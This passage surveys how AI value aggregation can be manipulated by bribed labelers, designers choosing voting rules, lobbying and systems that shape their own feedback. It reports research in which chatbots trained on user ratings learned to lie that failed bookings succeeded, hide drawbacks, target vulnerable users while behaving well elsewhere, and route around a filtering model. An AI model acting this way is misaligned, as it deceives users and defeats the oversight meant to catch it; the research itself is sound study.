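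Defenders of caps can reply that a cap limits influence without removing it. On the scale from 0 to 10, ten sincere participants out of 100 can move the mean by up to a full point, and a briber who buys ten reports can move it no further. Nobody has to identify the bribed reports, because the cap gives each person the same maximum influence, as an election does. This is a good argument against trimming, but it doesn't help people whose stake is unusually large. Under an equal cap, a student who can't afford college without a Pell Grant has no more say than a student who finds the subject boring.

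Evidence from outside the reports can separate some of the cases. If 20% of labelers hold an opinion that only 5% of the population shares, a random sample of 400 people would contain about 20 who hold it, rather than the 80 that the labelers' answers would predict, and the developer would have reason to investigate. The same sample couldn't expose a briber who had raised the opinion's share among labelers by one percentage point, because chance produces differences of that size. Repeating questions is less helpful, because a bribed labeler with clear instructions may answer with perfect consistency. Repetition can still identify careless labelers. In the kidney data, people gave a different answer to 6.9% of the questions they saw again.

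A developer can also protect minorities with guarantees that apply regardless of the count. If a guaranteed minimum of welfare depends on what people report, they have a reason to exaggerate, so it is safer to tie the guarantee to facts that someone can check. For example, a college admissions service could require its chatbot to mention the Pell Grant to any student who qualifies, and no number of bribed comparisons would change that. But someone has to choose which groups get a guarantee, and the groups that need one most may be too small or too little known for anyone to consider.

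## What if the manipulator is the designer or the AI system itself?

In voting theory, the attacker in electoral control is often the organiser, who has limited powers and can't change the voting rule. An AI developer often picks the participants, writes the questions, supplies the options, chooses the rule and decides what to do with the result. Such a developer can change the outcome by choosing a different rule, without having to attack the existing one. In the earlier example with 23 participants, plurality elects B, the Borda count elects C and instant runoff elects A.

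### Baum's argument

Baum argues that no appeal to what people want can take this power away from designers.

1. Someone must decide who counts, how to measure each person's values and how to combine them.
2. Each of these decisions has several ethically defensible answers.
3. Different answers can lead to different results, so a designer can pick whichever defensible answers give the result they want.
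4. Society's combined values can't show which answers are right, because they depend on the answers.

The first premise is hard to deny, since a designer who doesn't choose still gets a default, as RLHF developers did with the Borda count. Baum supports the second with examples. A designer could count every being that holds moral values, only those alive now, or only those who meet some moral standard. The system could measure the values people have today, the values they would have after long reflection, or the values an AI predicts they would have if they could reflect as well as it does. It could give everyone an equal say, or give more weight to strongly held values or to more sophisticated minds.

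Three questions with three possible answers each make 27 designs. If each design had an independent 5% chance of producing the result a designer wanted, there would be a 75% chance that at least one did. The real figure is probably lower, because designs that draw on the same people tend to produce similar results.

The college admissions chatbot illustrates the third premise. Most of its users would slightly prefer that it not mention the Pell Grant, but the few who need the grant gain much more from the mention than the others lose.

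| Who counts | Everyone has an equal vote | Strength of preference counts |
|---|---|---|
| All users | Leave the grant out | Mention it |
| Only students who gain from the grant | Mention it | Mention it |

A developer who would rather leave the grant out can choose "one person, one vote" among all users, and few people would call that rigged. In Baum's words, the developer has picked "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason".

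Letting participants vote on the rule does not answer the fourth premise, because that vote needs a rule too. Suppose the 23 participants know which option each rule would elect and rank the three rules accordingly. A plurality vote then selects plurality, because that rule elects B. A Borda count selects the Borda count, and instant runoff selects instant runoff, so the vote does not settle which rule to use. Baum credits Prasad with naming this difficulty the "democratic imposition problem".

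The argument shows that combined values can't be the only authority, but not that all designs are equally good. People don't need a vote to reject a rule that ranks answer A above answer B when every participant prefers B. Democracies face the same problem with their constitutions, and some still work much better than others.

Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard to judge such choices. An AI system could also follow a fixed ethical theory, such as maximizing happiness, or let people decide wherever this doesn't greatly reduce total happiness. But designers choose and interpret the theory too, and Baum accepts that they may be able to manipulate any framework. He also fears that they could use a biased vote to look legitimate, as authoritarian governments do. His summary of the paper shows a ballot from the 1938 referendum on Nazi Germany's annexation of Austria,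 with a larger circle for "yes" than for "no".

### Limiting the designer's freedom

A developer could publish its full procedure before collecting any reports, which would stop it from trying out 27 designs on the finished data. This doesn't help if the developer can predict the reports. A developer that knows most of its users are well-off can commit to majority voting and still be fairly sure that the grant will be left out. A commitment that covers a hundred future decisions is harder to exploit than one that covers a single decision. The commitment also has to cover recruitment, question wording, the removal of careless participants and any review after the count. For example, an internal review followed OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec, so a promise about the counting rule alone would have meant little.

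Publishing the reports as well would let outsiders repeat the count under other rules, but it conflicts with the secrecy that makes bribery harder. Removing names isn't enough if each participant's answers stay together. In a survey like OpenAI's, a briber could dictate the rankings for four unimportant prompts and use them as a signature. With 24 possible rankings per prompt, there are about 330,000 signatures, so among 1,000 participants the briber could choose one that nobody else was likely to submit. The briber could then look for it in the published file to check that the bribed participant had obeyed.

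A compromise is to publish only how many participants preferred each option in each pair. These totals are enough to recalculate Borda or Copeland results, but not instant-runoff results or medians of individual reward models. For the last two, the developer could show the full data to an auditor who agrees to keep it confidential.

The auditor could repeat the count under every defensible rule and report how often the winner changes. If it never changes, the choice of rule didn't matter. In the example with 23 participants, three rules give three winners, so an audit would show that the choice of rule decided the result, but not why the developer made that choice. An auditor who sees only the collected reports can't tell what people who were never invited would have said, and would have to survey a new sample to find out. If the developer hires the auditor, it may pick a lenient one.

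The developer could instead let another body choose the rule. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could decide how much weight each group gets at each stage of development. This would make it harder for developers to override the public with technical arguments. Someone still has to select the council and its experts, and a small council is easier to pressure or bribe than the public. But a council that gains nothing from a particular result has less reason to favour it. If the council chose the rule before the developer wrote the questions, it would have trouble foreseeing whom the rule would help. The developer would then know the rule when writing the questions, so someone else would need to check them.

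### Lobbying over the wording of values

Documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec state values in ordinary text. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) warns that this invites lobbying. People asked about their values often answer with slogans such as "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values". A slogan may express a considered view about safety or children, or only show which political side the writer is on. A system that has only the text can't tell the difference, so people who are good at spreading phrases gain influence over it.

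Lobbyists can exploit a vague principle even after it has been voted on. Edelman and colleagues cite "The AI should be fun", a statement from work on collective constitutions, as impossible to apply meaningfully across different situations. Even if every vote for such a principle is genuine, whoever trains the model decides what the principle means, so a lobbyist can campaign for the phrase during the vote and for a convenient interpretation afterwards.

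Edelman and colleagues propose recording values in a more structured form that includes the reasons behind them. They describe a method by Klingefjord and colleagues in which a language model interviews participants about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The method records what participants would pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, rather than labels like "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

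This may filter out some slogans, but it gives more power to whoever defines a value. One definition that Edelman and colleagues discuss excludes aims, such as acquiring wealth, that only serve some further purpose. That may be sensible, but a designer could make this choice about what to measure for the wrong reasons. A language model that conducts the interviews may also suggest values that participants then accept. Edelman and colleagues point out that after a long conversation, it is hard to separate what users wanted from what the model suggested.

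### Learning what people want while acting on it

An AI system can influence the reports that are supposed to guide it. This can happen without malicious intent if training rewards the system for that influence. The problem arises when a system keeps learning from people while it acts on what it has learned. In ordinary RLHF with a fixed dataset, people finish their comparisons before training begins, so the model can't influence those comparisons.

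*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier career, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". The child's influence over the answer depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent changes | The learning process is |
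|---|---|---|
| The same thing, equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor" | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | The answer when they disagree, but not the chance of each answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this | The answer | Riggable |

To define these terms, let h be everything that happens, and let e(h) be the average of the reward functions the system might learn from h, weighted by their probabilities. A policy π is the system's way of choosing actions. The process is *unriggable* if, at every point, the expected value

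$$\sum_h P(h \mid \text{events so far}, \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world, μ, determine the probability of each reward function R, and events only provide evidence about those facts:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is normally rewarded for winning. Before the flip, it can reverse the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing instead. There is still a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win and a 50% chance that it will be for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program gains by reversing the rewards, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

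In a riggable process, a system may make choices that are worse under every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is right, a child who knows both answers will still ask her and get 9, since asking the father would yield only 1. Armstrong and colleagues also simulated an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor". It avoided asking either parent, so its reward function remained an even mixture of the two careers, and it pursued the banker's money. It scored 4.9 under that mixture but −0.1 under the correct reward function.

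A chatbot that could choose which users to ask for feedback would be in a position similar to the child's. It could score well by asking people who are easy to please and avoiding those likely to complain. The aggregation rule might then count every report correctly and still give a distorted result.

Armstrong and colleagues propose telling the system to follow the instructions its designers would have put in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The system could still write its own instructions, but it would gain nothing by doing so. A rough equivalent for value aggregation is to collect people's reports before they use the system. However, they warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, which makes mistakes harder to correct.

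### When the system changes what people want

The parents in that example have fixed opinions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to people whose preferences, beliefs and emotions the system can change. A person may then rate the same action differently before and after the change.

In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he rates his first exposure to them −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who sincerely rates each further exposure +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in scores higher by converting him.

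A system that followed only Bob's initial preferences wouldn't turn him into a conspiracy theorist. But if he already were one, it would keep him one and draw him back if he began to change his mind. A system that followed only his final judgment would have an even stronger incentive to influence him. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this second system, because people judge an answer after reading it, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

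They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either can reward undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious lets the system act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would be at least as satisfied as if the system did nothing. This resembles a unanimity rule in which the voters are one person's possible selves, and in Bob's case it prevents the system from acting.

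In a vote, changing people's minds can have the same effect as bribery. In the earlier vote, which A won 520 to 480, an AI system could reverse the result by persuading 21 of A's supporters to prefer B. Strategyproof rules and identity checks wouldn't prevent this, because the persuaded voters are real people who report their preferences honestly.

### Evidence from user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot's booking tool failed but users couldn't see the error, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were considering something harmful, such as trying smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and could then rate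 later messages higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, so it raised its ratings by changing what users did.

The most worrying result for aggregation came from therapy conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from background information and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. Safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

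No real people took part, and the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does. Paid labelers are probably harder to target individually, because the model usually knows nothing about them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations between real users and Anthropic's Claude from late 2024 to late 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which users left moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The same was true when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, which many of them said they regretted. Ratings can therefore miss harm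 that users don't notice.

Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million. The study also can't show that users would have rated a better answer lower. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using it to select the best of up to 32 answers to 360 artificial prompts. This neither substantially raised nor lowered the share of answers that encouraged such dependence, which makes the reward model a safer guide than raw ratings seem to be.

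*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that the developers of a chatbot already in public use also found ratings unreliable. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common, and left earlier clarifying questions unrated. A model that predicted these ratings therefore scored long answers above useful questions. The developers decided against training directly on such predictions and used them only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers.

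The cause of flattery in trained models is less certain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most evidence is observational and doesn't separate the effect of a biased reward model from that of the training method.

### Sorting users and limiting influence

A model can also change the feedback it gets without changing anyone's mind. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes users who tend to choose the model closest to their politics, and models that move towards the average view of their own users. Suppose half the users are at 2 on a political scale from 0 to 10 and half are at 8, and two models start at 4.9 and 5.1. With a sensitivity of 1 in the paper's formula for choosing a model, about 55% of each camp chooses the nearer one. The two audiences' average views are then 4.7 and 5.3.

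If each model moves all the way to its audience's average, the gap between the models grows from 0.2 to 0.6 points, and after three more rounds it reaches 5.8. This calculation leaves out habit and the pull towards a neutral position, which the paper's model includes and which can slow the separation. Each model ends up with feedback from a different part of the population, much as if an organiser had divided up the participants.

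*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in a single step and in total, compared with a baseline. This could rule out Bob's conversion while allowing ordinary persuasion. The limits protect a close vote less well. If 21 of A's 520 supporters are almost indifferent, the system can reverse the result by shifting each of them slightly, which any reasonable limit would allow.

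A developer could look for such shifts by comparing users with a randomly chosen group that doesn't have access to the system. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of five percentage points in support for an answer, but it could easily produce a difference of two. The comparison becomes harder as more people use AI, because people without access to the system may use another one or hear its arguments from friends.
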